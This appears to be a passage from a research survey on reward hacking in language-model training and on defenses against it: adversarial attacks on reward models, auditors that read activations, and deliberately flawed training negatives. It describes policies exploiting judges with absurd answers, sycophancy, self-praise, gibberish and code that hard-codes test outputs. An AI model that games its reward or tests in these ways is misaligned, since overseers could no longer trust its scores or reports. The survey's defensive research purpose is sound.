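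This method can miss errors that the two reward models share. If annotators in both halves of the data preferred longer answers, both models will reward length and the gap between them won't reveal the problem. Human raters can check for such errors. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare successive versions of the policy, the ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

Later evidence suggests that a second reward model is most informative about extreme responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and measured the correlation between the gap in their scores and the gold reward. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting their quality, but −0.70 for the adversary's responses, where larger gaps tended to go with lower gold reward.

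#### Planting a known bias

A different approach is to build the flaw into the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this in an environment called CHERRL. In rubric-based training, a language model acting as judge scores each response against written criteria and takes the place of the reward model. CHERRL trains the policy on

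reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. Because the environment records the two parts separately, researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus at the expense of the task.

The researchers planted four biases: specific words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. They dated its onset to the first step at which two measures had both passed certain thresholds: the gap between total and clean reward, and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat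 arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common onset step. The six onsets ranged from step 68 to 478.

Hacking reduced performance on the task itself. On a test of instruction following, the starting policy scored 31.7, a policy trained on the clean reward scored 33.3, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On the general chat benchmark Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model grading the benchmark may have given higher scores to the same habits. Experimenters who use an outside language model as their gold standard face the same risk.

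CHERRL can test methods for detecting or preventing hacking, because the experimenter knows the right answer. It doesn't measure how exploitable an existing reward model is. The planted bonuses are simpler than natural flaws, and the "clean" judge is a language model with biases of its own.

### Predicting exploits before training

Wang and colleagues also found that the more strongly a planted feature was associated with success at the task, the earlier the policy exploited it. They measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, by comparing how often the feature occurred in successful and failed responses. The ordering held on both datasets, but they identified it after the runs had finished, and it covers only six cases.

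Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, recorded their predictions before training. They studied language-model judges, not reward models. Each judge compared the policy's answer to a math problem with a reference answer and decided whether the policy was right. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin collected 14 families of such answers and predicted which one a policy would exploit first. Their predictor is

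exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that belong to the family, and the false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts a typical example of the family as correct. Exposure is the product of the two, and multiplying it by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 responses per step, a trick that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 63% of the time gets about 6.5 rewards per step. A trick that makes up 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time gets about 0.7, so the policy should find the first trick sooner, even though it fools the judge less often.

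The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, hardly ever wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses belonged to any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on data that contained each family of tricks at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and varied which family got which rate. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges.

Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the trick that the policy exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by false-positive rate alone would have identified that trick in 6 of these runs, and ranking them by propensity alone would have identified it in 2.

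Ten further runs made the test harder. In six, the fine-tuning data contained only two tricks, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictors, and exposure was right every time. In the other four, a rule blocked one trick, and exposure was right in three. Over all 22 runs with exploitation, exposure was right in 21, compared with 8 for the false-positive rate alone. In the one failure, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the trick offered almost no advantage.

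This fits Shang and colleagues' result that a bad response usually spreads only if it scores above the policy's average. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of exposure that subtracts the average acceptance rate, and it separated exploited from unexploited tricks slightly better. The same result helps explain why all the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy usually got wrong. GRPO measures each response's reward relative to its group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. On hard problems the judges accepted about a fifth of the responses, so an accepted trick got a large boost. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and the boost was less than half as large. An experimenter who tested a judge only on easy prompts might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

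Higher accuracy did not mean less exploitation here either. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

The method ranks only the tricks on a list, so it can't discover new ones. It predicts which exploit the policy adopts first, but in several runs the policy later switched to a trick that fooled the judge more often. Most importantly, the researchers had to put the tricks into the policy themselves. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps in the main runs. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses and always succeeds has an exposure of only 0.26 at this scale, though the policy might still find it in longer runs with more responses.

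Applying the idea to reward models would mean replacing the false-positive rate with a score gap. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they predicted which block-stacking arrangement a robot policy would exploit. Their work and that of Lyu and colleagues both suggest that exploitability depends on the reward model and the starting policy together, so a robustness score for the reward model alone leaves out the effect of the starting policy.

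### How far the tests agree

Researchers have rarely used two of these tests on the same reward models. In one exception, Liu, Bo and colleagues ran all eight of their models on both RewardHackBench and the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better response.

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardHackBench | RM-Bench hard, all | RM-Bench hard, chat only |
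|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1 | 54.7 | 32.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8 | 69.4 | 55.0 |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9 | 62.7 | 29.2 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2 | 53.0 | 31.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8 | 50.5 | 20.7 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0 | 59.6 | 24.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5 | 56.9 | 26.4 |

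Across eight models, the Spearman rank correlation between RewardHackBench and the full set of hard comparisons in RM-Bench is only 0.26. The model that ranked first on RewardHackBench ranked fifth on RM-Bench, and the one that ranked last on RewardHackBench ranked fourth. On the chat pairs alone, the correlation rises to 0.74. This makes sense because RewardHackBench consists mainly of questions answered in prose, while math and code make up more than half of RM-Bench. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and chat is only one of several subsets that could be chosen, but the two benchmarks seem to agree on similar prompts, and neither seems to measure robustness in general.

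Evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on fixed pairs predicts the results of optimization. RM-Bench scores reportedly correlate with PPO results, but Malik and colleagues' data showed that a benchmark can predict best-of-16 results well and PPO results poorly. Wu and colleagues compared only two reward models, an ordinary one and one trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The second lost less accuracy on reWordBench, and a language-model judge preferred its best-of-64 selections. Best-of-64 is mild optimization, equal to 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so the comparison does not test whether the advantage would survive heavy training.

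Bukharin and colleagues found that the reward models that became harder to attack also let policies train for longer before quality fell. But they had trained those reward models on the same adversary's responses, so we can conclude little from this about whether attack success predicts the outcome of policy training for reward models built in other ways.

Attack success and performance on fixed pairs have been compared directly even less often. Wu and colleagues expected learned attacks to cause larger drops than their own hand-designed changes, but they did not run any learned attacks. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model has been tested both ways. It averaged 69.5% on RM-Bench, within a point of a leading Skywork model's 70.1%, but human annotators judged that Bukharin and colleagues' adversary had fooled it in 79% of cases.

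## Finding exploits with an adversary and training on them

One way to find exploits before a policy does is to train an adversary to search for them, then add what it finds to the reward model's training data. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described an early version of this idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that a system trained by reinforcement learning is in effect the opponent of its reward function, because it gains from any flaw, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the trained system rated highly and a human would rate poorly. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to spot them, and warned that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks.

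Two years later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed adversarial inputs among the sources of reward hacking and argued that a better reward model could in principle remove the problem. They noted that an agent can exploit only the adversarial inputs it can produce in its environment. This hardly restricts a chatbot, because the policy writes the text that the reward model scores.

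Amodei and colleagues did not implement their proposal, and Bukharin and colleagues considered the human annotation it required too expensive. An adversary can produce thousands of high-scoring responses, but something has to determine which are bad. Earlier work had trained adversaries against verifiers of math answers, where a program can check the result. No such program exists for open-ended responses, and recent methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

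### How Adv-RM attacks a reward model

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. The adversary is a language model, and reinforcement learning trains it to write responses that the target reward model scores well and the second one, here called the reference model, scores badly. For a response y, the adversary's reward is

r₁(y) − λ r₂(y) if r₁(y) > T

r₁(y) − 25 otherwise

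where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the reference model's score, and T is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Both models' scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so the adversary gains far more from lowering the reference score by one point than from raising the target score by one point. Once a response clears the threshold, the adversary mostly tries to make it as bad as possible in the reference model's terms.

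Three responses with invented scores show what each part of the formula does. T is 0 in this example.

| Response | Target score | Reference score | Reward with λ = 10 | Reward with λ = 1 | Reward with λ = 10 and no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 1 | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| Exploit | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad answer that both models score low | −1 | −3 | −26 | −26 | 29 |

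With the full formula, the exploit gets the highest reward. If both models have equal weight, the good answer gets the highest reward, because they both score it high and differ only in how high. Without the threshold, the adversary gets the most reward for writing a bad answer that both models score low.

Bukharin and colleagues' ablations fit this account. In their experiment with a gold reward model, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when the weights were equal, and to zero when the threshold was removed. The threshold also fits Shang and colleagues' finding that bad responses usually spread only if they score above the policy's average. T estimates that average at the start of training.

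The adversary starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares the reward of each of four responses to a prompt with the average reward of the other three. Bukharin and colleagues collect the adversary's responses during training and keep those that pass two tests. The target must score the response above T, and r₁ − λr₂ must have a z-score above 1.96 relative to the starting policy's responses. If r₁ − λr₂ were normally distributed, about 2.5% of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test.

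Human annotators confirmed all the adversary's attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% of those on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% of those on Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues also trained ordinary policies on the same reward models for 240 steps, three times as long as gave the best results. Annotators confirmed only 20%, 24% and 18% of those policies' responses, respectively, as successful attacks. The adversary has 8 billion parameters, so the largest model it exploited was more than 40 times its size.

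Each target had a different weakness (repeated prompts, gibberish inside long answers and missing punctuation, respectively). The attacks on Skywork's model transferred weakly to other models, and those on the two Nvidia models did not transfer between them. This is partly due to the design, in which Nvidia's smaller model was the reference for attacks on the other two, so the adversary's reward depended on finding responses that this model scored badly.

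### Retraining on the attacks

Each attack that passes the filter becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response comes from the starting policy. Bukharin and colleagues use only responses that the target scored above the starting policy's average, to avoid labeling poor responses as preferred. Since the target scores the attack higher still, every new pair is a hard negative that the target currently gets wrong.

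No annotator checks these pairs. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by the attack's high success rate, but annotators failed to confirm 17% and 21% of the attacks on the two Nvidia models. If the training pairs had a similar error rate, about 200 in every 1,000 would label a response as worse when it was as good as the other or better. The true figure may be lower, because Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller 8-billion-parameter models, and in the gold-model experiment every attack on held-out prompts succeeded.

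The training loop has four steps.

1. Train the adversary against the current reward model and filter its responses.
2. Add about 1,000 of the resulting pairs to the original preference data.
3. Train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Attack the new reward model and repeat, keeping the pairs from earlier rounds.

After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped. A third round brought little further gain in policy quality.

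They then trained policies on the resulting reward models. In the gold-model experiment, the policy's gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model, but it declined much less afterward. The policy's responses also grew only slightly longer. Gao and colleagues' formulas suggest that a reward model that is harder to exploit should produce a later and higher peak, but Adv-RM mostly just delayed the peak.

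There was no gold model for the human preference data, so Bukharin and colleagues had two language models and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model grade responses to 128 held-out prompts. The policy trained on the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. It was also more stable than policies trained on the average of several reward models, with or without a penalty for disagreement among them. RRM, which adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt, came closest to Adv-RM. Adv-RM hardly changed benchmark accuracy and took about three times as much computation as standard training.

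These results partly answer a question left open by Aouad and colleagues' work: how much a small number of well-chosen pairs can help. About 1,000 adversarial pairs per round extended useful training considerably but did little to raise the peak gold reward, which is what Aouad and colleagues measured.

In the gold-model experiment, policy quality at the end of training was highest with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell when Bukharin and colleagues added more. They suspect overfitting, because the pairs are not very diverse. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on whichever trick earns the most reward, and a second few hundred examples of missing punctuation add little to the first. A reward model could also overgeneralize from them, for example by learning that short or informal answers are bad. Wrong labels would also do more damage as their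 number grew. Bukharin and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### When disagreement fails to reveal bad responses

Adv-RM depends on the assumption that when two reward models disagree strongly about a response, the response is probably bad. The assumption held for the adversary's responses, where disagreement correlated at −0.70 with the gold reward, but not for ordinary responses, where the correlation was −0.05.

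A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that the two scores for a response are

r₁ = q + s + e₁

r₂ = q + s + e₂

where q is the response's true quality, s is an error that both models make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each. The gap r₁ − r₂ equals e₁ − e₂. For ordinary responses these specific errors are small and have little to do with quality, so the gap is uninformative. The adversary's responses are different. Bukharin and colleagues found that the target's scores for them were similar to its scores for ordinary responses, so a large gap can arise only when the reference score is low, and a low reference score usually means low quality. In effect, the reference model takes the place of the human in the 2016 proposal.

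For this reason, Bukharin and colleagues advise against subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training. Most responses during training are ordinary, and the penalty would mostly add noise to their rewards. Disagreement is useful for picking out extreme cases, which is how the 1.96 filter uses it.

The shared error s cancels out of the gap, so disagreement can't reveal it. Suppose flattery adds 2 points to both models' scores and a flattering answer has a true quality of −1, so both models score it 1. With λ = 10, the adversary's reward is 1 − 10 = −9, far below the reward for an exploit that raises only the target's score. The adversary therefore learns to avoid flattery, and the new preference pairs will contain little of it. A policy trained on the target would still gain from flattery, since a score of 1 is above average.

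Two reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors, because both learn any bias of the annotators. Amodei and colleagues raised the same concern in 2016 about combining reward functions, since some bad behaviors may affect all of them in a correlated way. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that all the reward models wrongly score as good. A reference model trained by different people on different data should share fewer errors with the target, though Bukharin and colleagues did not measure how much the choice matters.

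The adversary also writes only ordinary text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a search without this restriction finds nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scores above GPT-5's answers.

### Guiding the search with the reward model itself

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did not use a reference model. Their method, REFORM, determines whether a response counts as good or bad before the search begins, by choosing which policy writes it. They assume that a policy trained on the preference data writes good responses and that one trained on the same data with the preferences reversed writes bad ones. The reward model then steers each policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

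The steering happens one token at a time. At each step the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. To find a good response with a low score, Pathmanathan and Huang pick the token that minimizes

r(x, response so far including the token) − α log π(token)

where r is the reward model's score for prompt x, π is the policy's probability for the token, and α controls how much fluency matters. Suppose the policy is writing a refusal and could continue with "dangerous", which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a score of 1, or with "DANGEROUS", which has a probability of 0.05 and leads to a score of −0.5. With α = 0.5 the two values are 1.26 and 1.00, so the search picks the capitals. With α = 1 they are 1.51 and 2.50, and it keeps the ordinary word. To find a bad response with a high score, the search uses the reversed policy and maximizes r + α log π instead.

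Reward models are trained on complete responses, but the search uses them to score unfinished ones. Earlier work found that these partial scores work well enough in practice, although theory doesn't guarantee it.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because previous research had found that such pairs strongly influence what the reward model learns. The reward model already orders these pairs correctly by a wide margin. A variant of the good response counts as a failure only if it scores below the original bad response, and a variant of the bad response only if it scores above the original good one. Each failure on these pairs is therefore a large error, because the variant's score must differ from that of the response it was made from by more than the margin.

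Pathmanathan and Huang paired each failure with the original response from the other side of its pair, added the new pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10%, as expected if every selected pair produced two variants. Either nearly every search succeeded or the counts come from before the filtering. The latter seems more likely, because they report that with only five candidate tokens the search often failed to find bad responses with high scores. With ten or more it found them more often, but the text became less readable.

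Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison of training methods supports retraining from scratch, which Bukharin and colleagues also did. Retraining on the enlarged dataset reduced the reward model's preference accuracy from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Helpful-Harmless data. These small losses may be due to chance, because each test set had only 512 pairs and the sampling error of each figure is about 2 points. When they instead continued training the original BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changes in the network's internal representation raised it only to 52.3%.

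The REFORM paper tests robustness by using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to distort responses, either padding them with extra words, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. It reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average for reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, although the retrained models did slightly worse on capitalization. REFORM was also more robust than RRM, which enlarged the datasets eightfold.

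These figures are weaker evidence about exploitation than they seem, because the test's formula distorts only the better response in each pair. The test therefore measures how often the reward model wrongly marks down a good answer with odd spelling or capitals. An exploit is a bad answer that scores too high, and only half of REFORM's search looks for those. In one such case, the reward model gave 6.0 to an answer with misspelled terms that explained how to steal personal data, compared with 3.4 and 2.8 for the two original answers.

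The other half of the search could create new problems. It found a "good" response that is a garbled refusal to suggest a shampoo prank, which scored −3.6, while a suggestion to use dirt or cat litter scored 0.7. REFORM would train the reward model to prefer the refusal. Some people would disagree with that preference, and a reward model that learns to overlook garbled text might later score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a starting policy that does not write garbled text. This holds while the penalty is strong, but a reward model that relies on the penalty is not itself robust.

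They also trained policies on the new reward models, using best-of-16 selection, PPO and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs. In all three cases, a language-model judge found the responses slightly less harmful than with the original reward model, and readability stayed about the same. They stopped PPO early, so the experiment shows that REFORM doesn't damage ordinary training, but not whether reward hacking would set in later. Bukharin and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point.

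REFORM's main advantage is that it requires no prior list of weaknesses. For example, its search exposed a weakness in Qwen-based reward models involving several languages, which Mistral-based ones did not have. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search doesn't explain the failures it finds and can't generate every possible failure, and they do not claim that the resulting reward model is robust in general.

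### Detecting exploits from the reward model's activations

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a detector to run alongside it. Their method comes closest to the generative adversarial networks that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, because it trains two opponents against each other. A policy called the Hacker tries to exploit the reward model, and a classifier called the Auditor estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good.

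The Auditor doesn't read the response. Its input is the reward model's activations, the 4,096 numbers that the network computes just before it reduces them to a single score. The Hacker trains by PPO on

r + 0.5 log A − 0.1 × KL

where r is the reward model's score and KL is the divergence from the starting policy. The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor considers the response genuine and strongly negative when it does not, so the Hacker has to find responses that score highly and also escape detection.

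The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred responses from the original dataset that also pass a check specific to the task. For the exploits, Beigi and colleagues select from the Hacker's output with the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, as a multiple of the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in activation space and is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred response does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. With C = 0.9, S is 0.2 and the response looks like a real improvement, while with C = 0.1, S is 1.8 and it looks like an exploit.

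Training alternates between the Hacker and the Auditor. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it gets an update only when the Hacker is evading it, which keeps either side from getting too far ahead. The Auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 old exploits that had fooled it, so that it does not forget them.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on a modified reward,

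r × A^γ

with γ = 2 or 3. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the average value of A was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a response at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The reward model's own scores hardly differed, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading the text alone, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the reward model's activations contain information about exploitation that its score discards.

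Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three types of exploit: sycophancy, where the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; overlong summaries; and code that games its tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Every policy except the starting one was trained with PPO, and the last three columns differ in how the researchers dealt with exploits.

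| Measure | Starting policy | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summary (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Code that games its tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
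| Held-out code tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

Adv-RM roughly halved the rise in sycophancy that PPO caused. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to biases that Adv-RM's reward models share, which is the weakness expected from the cancellation of s. The weakness seems to be only partial, since a method that missed every shared error would probably not have reduced sycophancy by 20 points. Results were similar for the two 7-billion-parameter models they tested. Because Beigi and colleagues were running a competitor's method, Adv-RM might have done better if its designers had run it.

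#### How a detector differs from a retrained reward model

The last two columns of the table use the same adversary's responses in different ways, so they come close to a direct comparison. A retrained reward model has to use one score both to rank good answers against each other and to push exploits below them. Learning to push exploits down can disturb the ranking of good answers, as the collapse of Pathmanathan and Huang's fine-tuned model shows. A detector has its own weights and only has to separate two classes, so it can use the activations without changing how the reward model ranks anything.

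However, the combined reward changes the ranking of genuine responses. The rank correlation between their original and modified rewards was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.75 for code, so the Auditor reorders good answers considerably. Raising γ too far also reduced the quality of the policy. The multiplication requires positive scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee. If an exploit scored −2, multiplying by a number close to zero would raise its reward. The scores that Beigi and colleagues report lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

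Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen while the policy trains, so r × A^γ is as fixed as a retrained reward model, and a policy could in principle learn to exploit it too. A better explanation for the Auditor's advantage may be that it trained against a long series of changing attacks, while the reward model was retrained only once, rather than over several rounds as in Adv-RM. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the advantage came from detecting exploits or from longer adversarial training.

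Their measurements of the Auditor also need to be read with some care. Its average AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, was 0.82. They also report that it misclassified only 4% to 9% of each class, which would require an AUC above 0.85, so those error rates presumably come from an easier test. Its genuine examples came from the preference dataset and its exploits from the Hacker, so it might have learned to recognize the Hacker's style instead of exploitation. The gains in helpfulness and in tests passed suggest that it learned more than that, because an Auditor that flagged everything a policy wrote would have been useless for training one.

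An Auditor trained to detect one type of exploit gave some protection against others. One trained only on sycophancy cut the length of summaries from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length. It lowered the rate of code that games its tests only from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 20%.

The detector needs the reward model's activations, so it can't be used with reward models available only through an interface that returns scores. It also depends on the preference data to define quality, and Beigi and colleagues say it may miss failures that follow the same direction as human preferences or come from flaws in that data. The selection score S has a related weakness, because G treats a response as suspicious if it scores far above the one annotators preferred. As policies become better than the people or models that wrote the dataset, G will treat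 more of their best answers as suspicious, and only the comparison of directions in C keeps the Auditor from learning to penalize them.

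## Deliberately flawed responses as training negatives

An adversary such as Adv-RM's looks for responses that score highly, and something else then has to establish which of them are bad. A developer can instead start from a good response, damage it in a known way, and train the reward model to prefer the original. For example, changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a correct calculation makes it worse, so the developer doesn't need a second reward model or an annotator to tell which version is better. The pair goes into the training data whether or not the damaged response fools the current reward model.

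This convenience is also the method's main weakness. Planted flaws usually come with correct labels, but the reward model may already handle most of them, and training on those pairs improves it very little. Adv-RM adds only pairs that the target reward model gets wrong, though some of the labels may be mistaken.

### Why the difficulty of a negative matters

The Bradley-Terry loss shows how little. Take a pair with better response y⁺ and worse response y⁻, and let the margin m be r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is

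−σ(−m) × (∇r(y⁺) − ∇r(y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and ∇r is the change in weights that raises a response's score fastest. The factor σ(−m), which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct preference, sets the size of the update. It is about 0.0025 at a margin of 6 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model prefers the flawed response. A thousand pairs with a margin of 6 therefore carry about as much weight as three pairs with a margin of −2.

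The factor in brackets sets the direction of the update. If two responses are identical except for one flaw, their gradients mostly cancel, and the update mainly affects the computations that the flaw changes. A response about an unrelated subject differs from its partner in almost everything, so the update is spread over many more computations.

The margin in the formula is the reward model's margin at the current point in training. A reward model trained from scratch starts with margins near zero, so an easy pair initially has as much influence as a hard one. The easy pair loses influence only as the model learns to separate its two responses.

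Large weights are also dangerous when the label is wrong. Suppose the response labeled as flawed is the better one, and the model correctly scores it 2 points higher. The pair then pushes the model in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88, which is more than the combined weight of 350 correctly labeled pairs with a margin of 6.

### Responses written for other prompts

The cheapest flawed response is one that answers a different question. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, took such responses from the preference data itself. For each preference pair they drew two other pairs at random, which gave six responses to set against one prompt. Six responses make 15 pairs, the original and 14 new ones. Three rules supply the labels:

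- If both responses were written for the prompt, the annotators' preference stands.
- If only one was, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie, and the model should give each response a probability of 50%.

Eight of the 14 new pairs have an off-topic loser and six are ties.

The off-topic negatives were mainly meant to break the link between preference and spurious features, rather than to teach relevance. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer one. An off-topic response is about as likely to be long, or full of bold type, as an on-topic one, so these features no longer predict which response is preferred.

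Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested this by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. In the original pairs, the prefix appears only on the winner. In the eight off-topic pairs, it appears equally often on the winner and the loser, because preferred responses from other prompts carry it too. Across all nine pairs, when only one response has the prefix, that response wins about 56% of the time. The paper argues formally that the new pairs remove such effects entirely, but by this count they mostly dilute them. In the experiment, best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection chose prefixed responses less often with the new model than with an ordinary one.

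The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs, which would have produced about 9.8 million new ones. Because they expected most of these to be too easy, they ran the ordinary model on a random half and kept only the pairs on which its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. For an off-topic pair, this means a margin of about 1.4 or less. This left roughly 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs.

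Both models were versions of Gemma-2-9b-it that compare two responses instead of scoring each one alone. Their accuracy on RewardBench changed as follows.

| Category | Ordinary model (%) | With added pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Hard chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

Best-of-64 responses chosen by the new model averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992. Their win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. After a correction for length, it rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from the model no longer choosing long answers for their length.

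Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggested that reasoning got worse because math and code depend less on surface features, which leaves less to correct. That would explain a lack of improvement better than a loss of 4 points. Another possible cause is the labeling rule, which ranks each wrong solution below the correct one in the original pair but above off-topic text in four new pairs. This may train the model to reward relevance over correctness, though the paper doesn't test it.

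### Errors inserted into good answers

Inserting an error into a response keeps it on topic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes using code with deliberately inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of code. Because a person had inserted each bug, the researchers could measure how often a critic found it. RLHF on the tampered code greatly raised this rate. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task.

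CriticGPT writes text instead of scores, so it isn't a reward model. The result is still relevant because reviewers who miss a planted bug would also mislabel the code in a preference pair. Labeling the code as worse because it was tampered with, instead of relying on reviewers, avoids that mistake. McAleese and colleagues note that many of the reviewers lacked the knowledge some tasks required, so better-qualified reviewers would presumably have missed fewer bugs.

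Language models now write most of the deliberately flawed responses. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model while the policy is training. After each batch, a rule-based checker picks one of the policy's correct math solutions, and an assistant language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model, which also sees the reference answer, then takes one update on the pair. The positives therefore change with the policy, unlike those in a dataset built in advance. Hong and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking, though average accuracy rose only 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

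The type of flaw also affects difficulty. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a reward model for programs that solve optimization problems stated in words. Its negatives all run and return a value, but they represent the problem incorrectly. Programs that crash would be useless as negatives, since running them is enough to detect the flaw. The method also adds negatives with errors that ordinary sampling seldom produces.

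### Perturbed reasoning steps

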